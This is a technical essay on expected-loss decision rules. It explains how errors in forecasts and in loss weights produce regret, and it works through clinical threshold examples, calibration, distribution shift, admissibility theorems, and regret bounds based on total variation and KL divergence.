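# What expected-loss decision rules guarantee when environments change and utility weights are wrong

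## The expected-loss rule and its two inputs

An expected-loss decision rule is a way to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome of each action a probability and a loss, which is a number for how bad the outcome would be, and takes the action with the lowest average loss, weighted by probability. Doctors follow a rule of this kind when they prescribe a drug to every patient whose predicted risk of a heart attack exceeds some percentage, and so do lenders when they refuse applicants with a high predicted risk of default. In some American courts, judges see a score for the risk that a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Liver transplant programmes rank waiting patients by their predicted risk of dying without a new organ, and because organs are scarce, the cutoff depends on the supply.

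The procedure needs two inputs, the probabilities and the judgments of harm. Either can be wrong, and the calculation goes through just the same.

### The rule

Let a stand for an action and y for an outcome. The forecast, Q, is the probability distribution over outcomes that the decision-maker uses. The true distribution, P, governs outcomes in the environment where the decision-maker acts. A loss function L(a, y) gives a number for how bad it is to have taken action a when the outcome is y. Most decisions involve several kinds of harm at once, so designers often build the loss as a weighted sum:

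L(a, y) = Σ w_k c_k(a, y)

Each c_k measures one harm (deaths, say, or surgical complications, or money), and the weight w_k expresses how much a unit of that harm matters. The rule is then to choose the action that minimises the average of L under Q:

E_Q[L(a, Y)] = Σ_y Q(y) L(a, y)

If the decision-maker has information x about the individual case, Q(y) becomes Q(y | x), and the decision-maker chooses a policy, which maps information to actions. If the action can change the outcome, the forecast must include a separate distribution for each action.

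This calculation does not use P. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the practice as-if optimization, or plug-in decision making. An analyst specifies a model, estimates its parameters, and makes the decision that would be best if the estimate were accurate. Manski says the practice has some intuitive appeal when the analyst knows the model is correct, and less when it may not be. He proposes judging any such rule by how it performs across all the states of the world the planner believes possible, including those the model leaves out.

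### Wald and Savage

The formal theory goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who introduced weight functions and risk functions in a 1939 paper, according to a biographical page at the University of St Andrews. His later book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), assigns a loss to every pair of a true distribution and a decision, and defines "risk" as the expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering data. Wald treated the loss function as a "datum of the problem", an input the theory requires, and admitted that people may find it hard to put numbers on it. When errors are of completely different kinds, such as one that loses lives and another that loses money, he thought it might be desirable to cap the probability of one kind. He was even warier about probabilities. A procedure that minimises average risk is optimal if a prior distribution over the possible true distributions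 exists and the experimenter knows it, but Wald thought the experimenter usually does not know it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from objective probabilities and derived a utility function from axioms about preference. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probability and utility from such axioms, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. Someone whose preferences obey the seven postulates in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) chooses as though she had personal probabilities for events and maximised expected utility. This is the same as minimising expected loss if loss is defined as utility with the sign reversed. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* treats Savage's step as the culmination of the history of how economists came to equate rationality with Bayesian expected utility.

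Savage's seven postulates require a person's preferences to be consistent. A person can satisfy all seven with probabilities that bear no relation to observed frequencies, or with utilities that give too little weight to a serious harm. His argument therefore supports using the expected-loss rule but gives no reason to trust the probabilities and utilities put into it.

### The 9-to-1 example

The simplest useful case has two actions and two outcomes. A clinic must decide whether to intervene on a patient who may have a stroke. Let y indicate whether the stroke would happen without intervention. The loss is 1 for an unneeded intervention, 9 for a missed stroke, and 0 for a correct decision.

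| | Event would occur | Event would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0 | C_FP = 1 |
| Do not intervene | C_FN = 9 | 0 |

The subscripts stand for false positive and false negative. Write q for the forecast probability of the event. Intervening has an expected loss of (1 − q) × 1, because the intervention is wasted whenever the event would not have occurred. Doing nothing has an expected loss of q × 9. The clinic should therefore intervene when 1 − q is no larger than 9q, that is, when q is at least one tenth. With the costs left as symbols, the same steps give the decision threshold:

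t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10

For a patient with a forecast of 6%, intervening has an expected loss of 0.94 and waiting 0.54, so the clinic waits. At 25%, the losses are 0.75 and 2.25, so the clinic intervenes, even though three in four such patients would have been fine without it. Similarly, Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

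Elkan notes that multiplying both costs by the same positive number does not change any decision. Costs of 2 and 18 give the same threshold as costs of 1 and 9, so in this example the designers can only get the ratio wrong.

Anyone who sets a threshold t therefore also sets a ratio, (1 − t)/t, whether or not they thought about it. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets a threshold of 5% as meaning that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. For statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* translates a suggested starting threshold of 7.5% into a trade-off of about 12 to 1. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. One response is to test a model over a range of thresholds. *Integrating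 Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%, which correspond to ratios from 19 to 1 down to 1 to 1.

The zeros in the table are a simplification, because a disease caught in time can still do harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how to allow for this, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for an operation on a benign tumour, and 0 for correctly leaving a benign tumour alone. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The 9 in the running example is likewise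 best read as the extra harm of missing an event over catching it.

The error rates that Wynants and colleagues report show how much the ratio matters. Among 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer (the proportion in the ADNEX data), doctors using the 6% threshold would miss about 8 cancers and operate needlessly on about 230 women. At 31%, the threshold that minimises the total number of errors and so treats both kinds as equally bad, they would miss about 49 cancers and operate needlessly on about 88 women. The 31% threshold leads to far fewer errors, but on the estimates of harm above, those errors would leave about 44 women dead or severely ill, compared with about 18 at the 6% threshold.

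Assigning zero loss to correct decisions can also distort the total cost of a policy, even when it doesn't change which action is best in a single case. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data, which charges a bank 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, and nothing for correct decisions. He argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank's assets unchanged whoever the applicant is. He is right that the table gives wrong totals. In his example, two groups of four customers have effects on the bank's assets that differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6. The error doesn't change which applicants the bank should refuse. Both the published table and a corrected one, in which a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1, lead to refusal once the probability of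 default reaches one in six.

### Regret and calibration

Comparing rules requires a measure of how badly a choice turned out, and raw loss is a poor one, since some situations are bad whatever anyone does. Regret is the true expected loss of the chosen action minus that of the best available action:

Regret(a) = E_P[L(a, Y)] − min_b E_P[L(b, Y)]

Both terms use the true distribution and the true weights, so regret doesn't depend on how a particular case turns out. If a patient with a true risk of 5% has a stroke after the clinic correctly decided not to treat her, the loss is 9 and the regret is zero.

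In the running example, the clinic's regret is zero when it chooses the better action. When it chooses the worse one, its regret is the gap between the expected losses of intervening, 1 − p, and waiting, 9p, where p is the true risk. This gap equals 10 × |p − 0.10|. If the forecast is 6% and the true risk is 20%, the clinic waits, with an expected loss of 1.8. Intervening would have had an expected loss of 0.8, so the regret is 1. If the forecast is 30% and the true risk is 60%, the forecast error is larger, but the clinic intervenes, which is the better action, so the regret is zero. Forecast errors cause regret only when the forecast and the true risk are on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, and that regret grows with the distance between the true risk and the threshold.

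An analyst can't observe a single patient's true risk but can check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Wynants and colleagues explain that among 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%, we should expect 30 malignancies. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a share q of the patients with forecast q would have the event, so the average loss the clinic computes for that group is the average loss it will get. The right threshold then depends only on the losses assigned to each outcome. Otherwise, it also depends on how common the disease is and on the model's error rates at each possible threshold.

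Calibration is a much weaker property than a correct forecast for each person. In a population where 8% of people have strokes, a model that forecasts 8% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. A clinic using it would treat no one, including a patient whose age and blood pressure put her risk at 40%. The regret in her case is 3, compared with the best decision a clinic could make using her age and blood pressure.

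### How a forecast stops fitting

A model can be calibrated in the setting where it was developed and miscalibrated elsewhere. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the distribution the forecast is based on and the one it is applied to. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk at each input value does not. For example, a clinic that fitted its risk score to patients in their fifties begins to see patients in their eighties. If the score captured the relationship between inputs and outcome exactly, it would still be correct. Real scores only approximate that relationship, usually best where data were plentiful, so errors for older patients that seldom mattered before now matter more.

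In label shift the base rate changes, while people with the event, and people without it, look the same as before. Elkan derives the correction from Bayes' rule. If the base rate moves from b to b′, the odds in each forecast should be multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

If a score from a specialist hospital, where 20% of patients have the disease, is used in a general practice, where 5% do, a forecast of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 2.3%. A doctor who acts on the uncorrected score intervenes, with a regret of about 0.77 under the 9-to-1 costs. Correcting the score for the new base rate gives the exact risk, but only under Elkan's assumption that nothing else has changed. That assumption is doubtful for a real move from hospital to general practice, because the patients with the disease whom a specialist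 sees tend to have more severe cases.

Concept shift is a change in the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Suppose a new drug halves the stroke risk of patients with the same age and blood pressure as before. A patient with a forecast of 16% now has a true risk of 8%, which is below the threshold. Correcting the forecast requires collecting new outcomes, because knowing the new mix of patients does not show how their risk has changed.

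Using a score can also cause the change. Manski recalls a comparison that the economist Trygve Haavelmo drew in 1943 between an astronomer and a planner. The astronomer cannot interfere with events and predicts them on the assumption that no one else will. The planner intends to interfere and has to hope that some elements of the old system will hold steady when he does. A clinic that uses a stroke score is in the planner's position. It treats the patients with high scores, so its records now show few strokes among them. An analyst who refits the score to those records without allowing for the treatment will conclude that these patients were never in much danger, and a clinic that follows the refitted score will be less likely to treat them.

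### How a loss function goes wrong

The simplest fault is misweighting, where the loss function includes the right harms but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose an unneeded intervention is twice as bad as the designers assumed. The losses are then 2 and 9, and the threshold should be 2/11, or about 18%, instead of 10%. Every patient whose risk is between those two thresholds gets an intervention she would be better off without.

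An omitted attribute is something that matters but is missing from the loss function, so its weight is in effect zero. For example, designers may count the complications of an operation but leave out the months of lost work. If every patient lost the same amount, this would have the same effect as setting C_FP too low, and a new ratio would fix it. But if the loss falls mainly on some patients, such as those in manual jobs, no single ratio is right for everyone, and the designers have to add the missing term.

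A third fault is that the outcome variable may not measure what the decision-maker cares about. A court may want to prevent crimes but have data only on arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Its decisions can then be poor even if the score is perfectly calibrated for arrest and the weights exactly reflect how much the court cares about preventing crime. Better forecasts of arrest or better weights will not generally fix this.

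The word "weight" has two uses in this field. ADNEX combines a woman's age, the level of a blood marker called CA125, the diameter of the tumour and several other predictors, and a fitted coefficient determines how much each one counts. These coefficients are predictor weights. They affect a patient's predicted risk, and data can show them to be wrong. The losses of 95, 15 and 5 are outcome weights. They also depend on data, because they estimate how often each error ends in death or severe illness, but the decision to count those harms equally and to count nothing else is a value judgment. Changing an outcome weight moves the decision threshold but not the predicted risk.

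### When both inputs are wrong

A change of environment can make both inputs wrong at once. Wynants and colleagues point out that estimates of harm and benefit may not carry over to another time or place. Where waiting lists for specialists are long, for instance, a false positive does more harm because it delays someone who needs the appointment.

An error in the risk score can cancel an error in the cost weights. Suppose an unnecessary intervention costs 1 and a missed case costs 4, so the right threshold is 20%. The clinic instead uses costs of 1 and 9, which give a threshold of 10%, but its score reports half of each patient's true risk. A patient at 20% then shows up as 10%, and the clinic makes the right decision for everyone. If an analyst corrects the score but leaves the weights alone, the clinic will also intervene on patients with true risks between 10% and 20%, with a regret of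 up to 0.5 for each. If the score had doubled the risks, the errors would have compounded, and the clinic would have intervened on everyone above 5%.

Every forecast and every set of weights is imperfect, so the useful questions are what is the most regret an error of a given size in either one can cause, and what must be true of the environment for that limit to hold. It also matters whether the limit for both errors together exceeds the sum of the separate limits. Some of these questions have exact mathematical answers, as do the questions of when the rule is optimal and how much is lost by replacing it with a more cautious one. The size of the errors in hospitals, courts and banks has to be measured.

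## Theorems for a correct forecast and correct weights

If the forecast Q equals the true distribution P and the weights are right, the expected-loss rule has zero regret by definition, because the average losses it compares are the true ones. The result extends to policies. If a clinic minimises expected loss for each patient given her age and blood pressure, it also achieves the lowest average loss over all its patients of any policy that uses only that information, because the average is a weighted sum of the individual expected losses. A policy that uses more information might do better.

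In practice nobody knows P exactly. Since Wald, statisticians have studied decision-makers who know only that P belongs to some set of distributions, and who have some data to help identify it.

### Admissibility and complete classes

Let θ label the possible distributions. A decision procedure δ maps data to actions, and its risk r(θ, δ) is its expected loss when θ is the true distribution. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher for every θ and lower for at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it.

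A Bayes rule starts from a prior π, which gives each θ a probability, and minimises the average risk:

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) r(θ, δ)

This is the expected-loss rule for someone whose forecast mixes the possible distributions according to the prior and the data.

Suppose first that there are finitely many possible distributions. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that every Bayes rule whose prior π gives each θ a positive probability is admissible, and that every admissible procedure is a Bayes rule for some prior. To prove the first result, suppose some procedure dominated the Bayes rule. Its risk would be lower at some θ and no higher at any other, so its average risk under π would also be lower. This is impossible because the Bayes rule minimizes average risk under π.

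The second half has a geometric proof. Each procedure can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its risks at the different θ. These points form a convex set because a decision-maker can randomise between procedures. An admissible procedure lies on the set's lower boundary. A flat surface touches the set at that point, and the coefficients in its equation, rescaled to sum to one, are the prior.

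A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if its prior gives a possible distribution zero probability. Suppose a group of patients has a risk of either 10% or 25%, and a clinic with the 9-to-1 losses gives 25% zero probability. At 10%, intervening and waiting both have an expected loss of 0.9, so waiting is a Bayes rule. But intervening is much better at 25%, so waiting is inadmissible. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, give two conditions that each exclude such cases when the list of distributions is infinite. Either the Bayes rule is the only one for its prior, or the prior gives positive probability to every region of possible θ and expected loss varies continuously with θ.

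Theorems in the other direction are called complete class theorems. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by some member. Wald proved that the Bayes rules form a complete class under strong assumptions, mainly that the sets of distributions and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that losses vary continuously. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) outlines the proof, which approximates the problem by a finite game between the decision-maker and an opponent who picks the distribution. The opponent's best strategy is to randomise, and the probabilities in that strategy serve as a prior.

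Those assumptions fail in some ordinary problems, such as estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared-error loss when the mean could be any number. The sample mean is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior. It is a limit of the Bayes rules for normal priors with larger and larger variances. Duanmu and Roy quote a theorem by Lawrence Brown that covers many such problems. If the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit for extreme actions, then, under some technical conditions, every admissible procedure is a limit of Bayes rules. The converse is false. Charles Stein showed that when there are three or more means to estimate at once, the vector of sample means is inadmissible, although it too is a limit of Bayes rules.

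These theorems are a good reason to look for decision procedures among the Bayes rules, but not to trust any particular one, since they hold for any prior, however wrong. Suppose the clinic's patients all have the same risk, either 5% or 25%. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is 0.45 for waiting and 0.95 for intervening. If it is 25%, the expected loss is 2.25 for waiting and 0.75 for intervening. A clinic that starts out 99% sure of the lower risk will wait. It will still wait after looking up two earlier patients and finding that both had strokes, because the probability of the higher risk will have risen only to 20%, and intervening is better only when that probability is above 25%. Waiting regardless of what the records show is therefore an admissible policy for a clinic with two records, but its regret is 1.5 per patient if the true risk is 25%.

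Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser call admissibility "an admittedly weak optimality criterion". Their main theorem is that a procedure is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule for a prior that gives every θ positive weight, which may be infinitesimal (smaller than any ordinary positive number). A decision-maker can therefore be arbitrarily close to certain of something false and still have an admissible procedure.

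### Decision calibration

A forecast can be wrong about many individual cases and still support good decisions. If it is fully calibrated, no policy that sees only the forecast can beat the expected-loss rule, whatever the loss function. But in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the dimension of the outcome, and show that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

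For each action a, let R_a be the set of forecasts at which a would be the best action if the forecast were true. A forecast f(X) of an outcome Y is decision calibrated if

E[1{f(X) ∈ R_a} (Y − f(X))] = 0 for every action a

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The clinic's forecasts fall into two regions, below 10% and above it. The score is decision calibrated if the average forecast equals the stroke rate among patients in each region, so it has to meet only two conditions, however many different forecasts it produces.

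The following score for 1,000 patients meets both:

| Forecast | Patients | Strokes predicted | Strokes without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 | 8 | 32 |
| 8% | 600 | 48 | 24 |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The score is bad, since patients in its lowest category have four times the risk of patients in the next category up. But the total it predicts below the threshold, 56 strokes, is correct.

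Kiyani and colleagues prove that when a forecast is decision calibrated, the expected-loss rule is minimax optimal among policies that use only the forecast. Across all environments in which the forecast would be decision calibrated, the rule's worst expected loss is no higher than that of any other such policy.

The proof uses the fact that an action's expected loss is linear in the probability of the outcome. The clinic waits for every patient with a forecast below 10%, so its loss on those patients depends only on how many of them have strokes, and decision calibration fixes that number. The clinic's total loss is therefore 654 in every environment consistent with decision calibration, from 56 missed strokes with a loss of 9 each and 150 unneeded interventions with a loss of 1 each. The forecasts are exactly right in one of those environments, where no forecast-based policy has a loss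 below 654. Every other forecast-based policy therefore has a worst-case loss of at least 654.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and another policy may do better in a particular environment. With the figures in the table, the clinic would reduce its loss by 120 if it intervened on the patients with a forecast of 4%, but if the forecasts were right, intervening would increase its loss by 120. A clinic that knows only that its score is decision calibrated can't tell whether intervening would reduce or increase its loss.

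The calibration is also specific to one loss function and one set of actions, because these determine the regions. Suppose the clinic decides that a missed stroke is 19 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. The threshold falls to 5%, which puts the patients with forecasts of 4% and 8% on opposite sides of it. The score is no longer decision calibrated for these weights. The clinic expects a loss of 854 but has an actual loss of 1,334, mostly because it doesn't intervene for the 200 patients in the lowest category, 32 of whom have strokes.

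An approximate version of the theorem allows for small errors. If the number of strokes in each region can differ from the prediction by up to ε per member of the whole population, the rule's worst-case loss is within mLε of the lowest possible, where m is the number of actions and L is the largest rate at which any action's expected loss changes with the probability. For the clinic, m is 2 and L is 9, so if each region's count can be off by 5 strokes per 1,000 patients, the rule's worst-case loss is at most 90 per 1,000 patients above the lowest possible.

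Kiyani and colleagues also measured what can happen without decision calibration. They trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals and Californian house prices by minimising squared error, which ensures only that a model's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. When the bicycle test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the expected-loss rule had a mean utility of 0.474, against 0.463 for a rule designed for the worst case. They then changed the outcomes in the way most harmful to the expected-loss rule, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts. The expected-loss rule's mean utility fell to 0.393, below the worst-case rule's 0.412. The differences are small, and the researchers invented the utility functions.

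### Forecasts that serve any set of weights

If designers expect to revise their weights and can list the candidate loss functions in advance, they can ask for a forecast that meets the regional conditions for every function on the list. Kiyani and colleagues show that the expected-loss rule is then minimax optimal for each of those functions.

Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, do not need the list. A forecaster issues a prediction in each of T rounds, and an adversary who knows all the earlier predictions chooses the outcomes. Users with different loss functions each act as if the predictions were true. Roth and Shi measure a user's swap regret, which is how much she could have gained by consistently replacing some actions with others, such as intervening every time she waited. They want every user's average swap regret to shrink towards zero,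 even though the forecaster knows nothing about anyone's losses.

When the forecast is a single probability, each region R_a is an interval for every loss function. This is because the expected loss of each action is a straight line as a function of the probability, and the forecasts at which one line is lowest form an interval. A forecaster whose predictions are right on average within every interval therefore meets the regional conditions of all users at once.

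With no error, the interval condition would be the same as full calibration, since a single forecast value is a very short interval. With some error, the interval condition is easier to approach, because errors at neighbouring values can cancel within an interval, whereas calibration error is summed over all the forecast values. Total swap regret under Roth and Shi's method grows at about √T, which is the best possible rate. The best calibration algorithms they knew of gave T^(2/3), and an earlier result shows that calibration can't reach √T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, average swap regret after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.01 per round with their method and 0.05 with calibration.

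The results are weaker when the forecast has more dimensions. Beyond two dimensions, Roth and Shi have to assume that the number of actions has a known limit and that users' choices vary smoothly with the forecast. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

With a forecast of this kind, designers can change the weights without refitting the score. A clinic that moves from 9-to-1 to 19-to-1 changes its threshold from 10% to 5% and keeps the same forecasts, because they already had to be right on average below 5%. This works only for harms that the forecast covers, so designers who discover an omitted attribute, such as months of lost work, need a forecast of that too. Low swap regret is a modest guarantee. The clinic in the table has no swap regret under the 9-to-1 weights, since it would have done worse by intervening on everyone below 10% or by waiting for everyone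 above. It could still have saved 120 by treating the patients with forecasts of 4% and 8% differently.

### The optimizer's curse

The results so far assume that the forecast is either true or right on average where it matters. Real forecasts are estimated from limited data, and their errors can cause trouble even when the environment never changes.

Suppose a decision-maker has three options that are all worth zero. She has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and she takes the option with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the option she takes is worth, on average, 0.85 less than she estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It grows with the number of options, and with ten the average shortfall is about 1.54.

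*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, without assuming normal distributions, for a decision-maker who picks the action with the lowest estimated loss. The lowest estimate is never above the estimate for the truly best action, so if the estimates are unbiased, it is on average no higher than that action's true loss. The chosen action's true loss can't be lower than the best action's, so on average the lowest estimate is at or below the true loss of the chosen action.

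The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then seldom decide the choice. Smith and Winkler's original simulation of this contained a mistake, but the corrected numbers in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) still show the disappointment shrinking as the gap between the options widens.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the decision-maker is too optimistic about the option she picks, but the option with the highest estimate is still her best choice. When some estimates are noisier than others, she may also choose the wrong option. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 2 with an error of standard deviation 2, and option B has an estimated value of 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. If the true values of such options average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected value given the estimate is 0.4 for A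 and 1.2 for B. If she takes the estimates at face value, she chooses A, whose expected value is 0.8 lower than B's.

Smith and Winkler recommend the adjustment used in that example. They use Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, and to pull noisier estimates further. If the prior is right, the expected-loss rule leads to no systematic disappointment after the adjustment. The curse therefore comes from treating estimates as if they were the decision-maker's full forecast.

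Researchers often skip the adjustment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published in *Management Science* over the previous decade. All but two estimated the benefit of a new policy from a fitted model in a way that leaves this bias in the result. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the correction that values the chosen option most accurately need not be the one that minimises regret.

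### Noisy estimates and the cautious rule

Overestimating the winner by 0.85 standard deviations is a limited error. When actions can be of any size, plugging in an estimate can do unlimited damage. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, analyse a policy-maker who sets an instrument such as an interest rate to bring the economy closer to its targets. In the simplest case there is one target and the outcome is 1 unit short of it. Setting the instrument to a moves the outcome by θa, so the loss is

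L(θ, a) = (1 − θa)²

If the policy-maker knew θ, she would set a = 1/θ and have no loss. She has only an estimate X, normally distributed around θ with variance σ². The plug-in rule treats X as exact and sets a = 1/X. This action is enormous when X is near zero, which is likely enough to make the expected loss infinite for every θ other than zero, no matter how small σ is.

The plug-in rule also often does worse than leaving the instrument alone. This happens whenever X has the wrong sign or is less than half of θ, because the policy-maker then pushes in the wrong direction or overshoots by more than the original shortfall. When θ equals σ, the probability that the rule does worse is 30.9%.

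Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend what they call the cautious rule, which economists have known since the 1960s. It comes from minimising expected loss with the uncertainty about θ included. If the policy-maker had no prior information about θ, then after seeing X she would regard it as normally distributed around X with variance σ². Her expected loss from an action a is 1 − 2aX + a²(X² + σ²), which is lowest at

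a = X / (X² + σ²)

With σ = 1 and an estimate of 5, the plug-in action is 0.20 and the cautious action is 0.19. With an estimate of 0.1, the plug-in action is 10 and the cautious action is 0.10. The cautious action never exceeds 1/(2σ), and in this one-target problem the cautious rule dominates doing nothing.

With two or more targets, however, the instrument might move one outcome towards its target and another equally far away from its own, in which case any action does harm. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that doing nothing, whatever the data, is the only rule that minimises worst-case risk in this setting. It is another admissible procedure that ignores all the evidence.

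The cautious rule offers slightly less protection. For a single instrument and symmetrically distributed errors, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the rule's expected loss is never more than 16.9% above that of doing nothing. For normal errors, a numerical search from a million starting points found a maximum of 10.4%, but this bound is unproven. As the estimates become more precise, the rule's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable, whereas the expected loss of doing nothing does not improve. With enough targets, the plug-in rule's risk is finite, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on how the errors in the estimates are correlated.

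Risk can be infinite only if actions and losses have no upper limit. A clinic that can only intervene or wait never loses more than 9 on a patient, so noisy estimates can't make its risk infinite. The results for the cautious rule also assume that X is right on average. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the estimate may be biased, even very slightly, doing nothing is also the only minimax rule in the one-target problem. Data from a different environment are one source of such bias.

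## Theorems for a wrong forecast

A forecast built on data from one environment can be biased in another, and more data from the old environment will not remove the bias. The regret is still bounded if the forecast error is bounded. Suppose the weights are right and only P and Q differ.

### The total variation bound

Total variation distance, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If a patient's forecast risk of a stroke is 6% and her true risk is 20%, the distance is 0.14. When there are more than two outcomes, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

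Let every loss lie between 0 and M. Let a be the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, and b the action with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution. The bound on regret takes three steps. Begin by adding and subtracting the expected losses under the forecast:

Regret(a) = {E_P[L(a, Y)] − E_Q[L(a, Y)]} + {E_Q[L(a, Y)] − E_Q[L(b, Y)]} + {E_Q[L(b, Y)] − E_P[L(b, Y)]}

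Next, drop the middle pair of braces. Its contents can't be positive, because a has the lowest expected loss under Q.

Finally, limit what remains. Each remaining pair of braces compares the average loss of a single action under two distributions. Changing Q into P means taking a total probability of TV(P, Q) away from some outcomes and giving it to others. Since no two losses differ by more than M, this changes the average by at most M × TV(P, Q). Therefore

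Regret(a) ≤ 2M × TV(P, Q)

*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same argument for classifiers that return a set of answers, such as several possible diagnoses. With utilities between 0 and 1, its limit is twice the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 4 × TV. This is twice as large as necessary because it counts both the outcomes that became more likely and those that became less likely, although only one of these groups can add to each difference in expected utility.

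The factor of 2 can't be reduced in general. Suppose a missed event and an unneeded intervention each carry a loss of M, the forecast is exactly 50%, and the clinic intervenes when the two actions tie, as they do here. If the true risk is 45%, the expected loss is 0.55M from intervening and 0.45M from waiting. The regret is 0.10M, which is exactly 2M times the forecast error of 0.05.

If the action affects the outcome, each action has its own forecast and its own error. The same steps then give a limit of M times the sum of the errors for a and b. A clinic may have an excellent forecast for patients it leaves alone and a poor one for patients it operates on. The error in the poor forecast counts fully towards the limit even if the clinic decides not to operate.

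### The bound for a threshold rule

The largest loss in the 9-to-1 example is 9, so the general bound on the clinic's regret is 18 times the forecast error. A threshold rule has a tighter one. For a patient with true risk p and forecast q,

Regret ≤ (C_FP + C_FN) × |p − q|

and the regret is zero if p and q are on the same side of the threshold t. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, give a short proof for costs that add up to one. A wrong choice has a regret of (C_FP + C_FN) × |p − t|, as in the running example, and t then lies between p and q, so p is at least as far from q as it is from t.

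For the clinic, the multiplier is 10 instead of 18. An extra percentage point of risk raises the expected loss of waiting by 0.09 and lowers that of intervening by 0.01, so the difference between them changes by 0.10. The general bound gives 18 because it allows each loss to change by 0.09, in whichever direction does more harm.

An analyst who can limit the forecast error can do better still, because she can see how far each forecast is from the threshold. If no forecast is off by more than ε, the regret for a patient with forecast q is at most

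(C_FP + C_FN) × (ε − |q − t|)

or zero if that is negative. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 700 have a forecast of 3%, 200 a forecast of 8% and 100 a forecast of 30%, and that every forecast is within 5 percentage points of the truth. The clinic is certain to make the right decision for the patients at 3% and 30%. Its regret is at most 0.3 for each patient at 8%, or 60 in total. Multiplying the largest possible error by 10 for every patient would have given 500.

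### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Analysts often fit forecasts by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The average log loss of Q exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation distance:

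TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2)

Combined with the general bound, it limits regret to 2M × √(KL/2). Each step towards a more convenient measure of error makes the limit looser, as the patient with a forecast of 6% and a true risk of 20% shows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual regret from waiting | 1.00 |
| Threshold bound (10 × forecast error) | 1.40 |
| Total variation bound (18 × forecast error) | 2.52 |
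| Total variation bound with Pinsker's inequality | 4.26 |

Because of the square root, halving the limit on regret requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The divergence is infinite whenever the forecast gives zero probability to something that can happen, however unlikely. Pinsker's inequality then gives no limit, even if the total variation distance is tiny.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński extend the result from one case to a whole population. For the clinic, average regret is at most 10 × √(excess/2), where the excess is the amount by which the score's average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable. The same score satisfies the corresponding limit for every pair of error costs, because the costs affect only the threshold, so the designers can choose the costs after fitting the score. But the limit is fairly loose. An excess of 0.002 per patient allows an average regret of 0.32, while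 a clinic that ignored the score and never intervened would have an average loss of 0.72 if 8% of patients have strokes.

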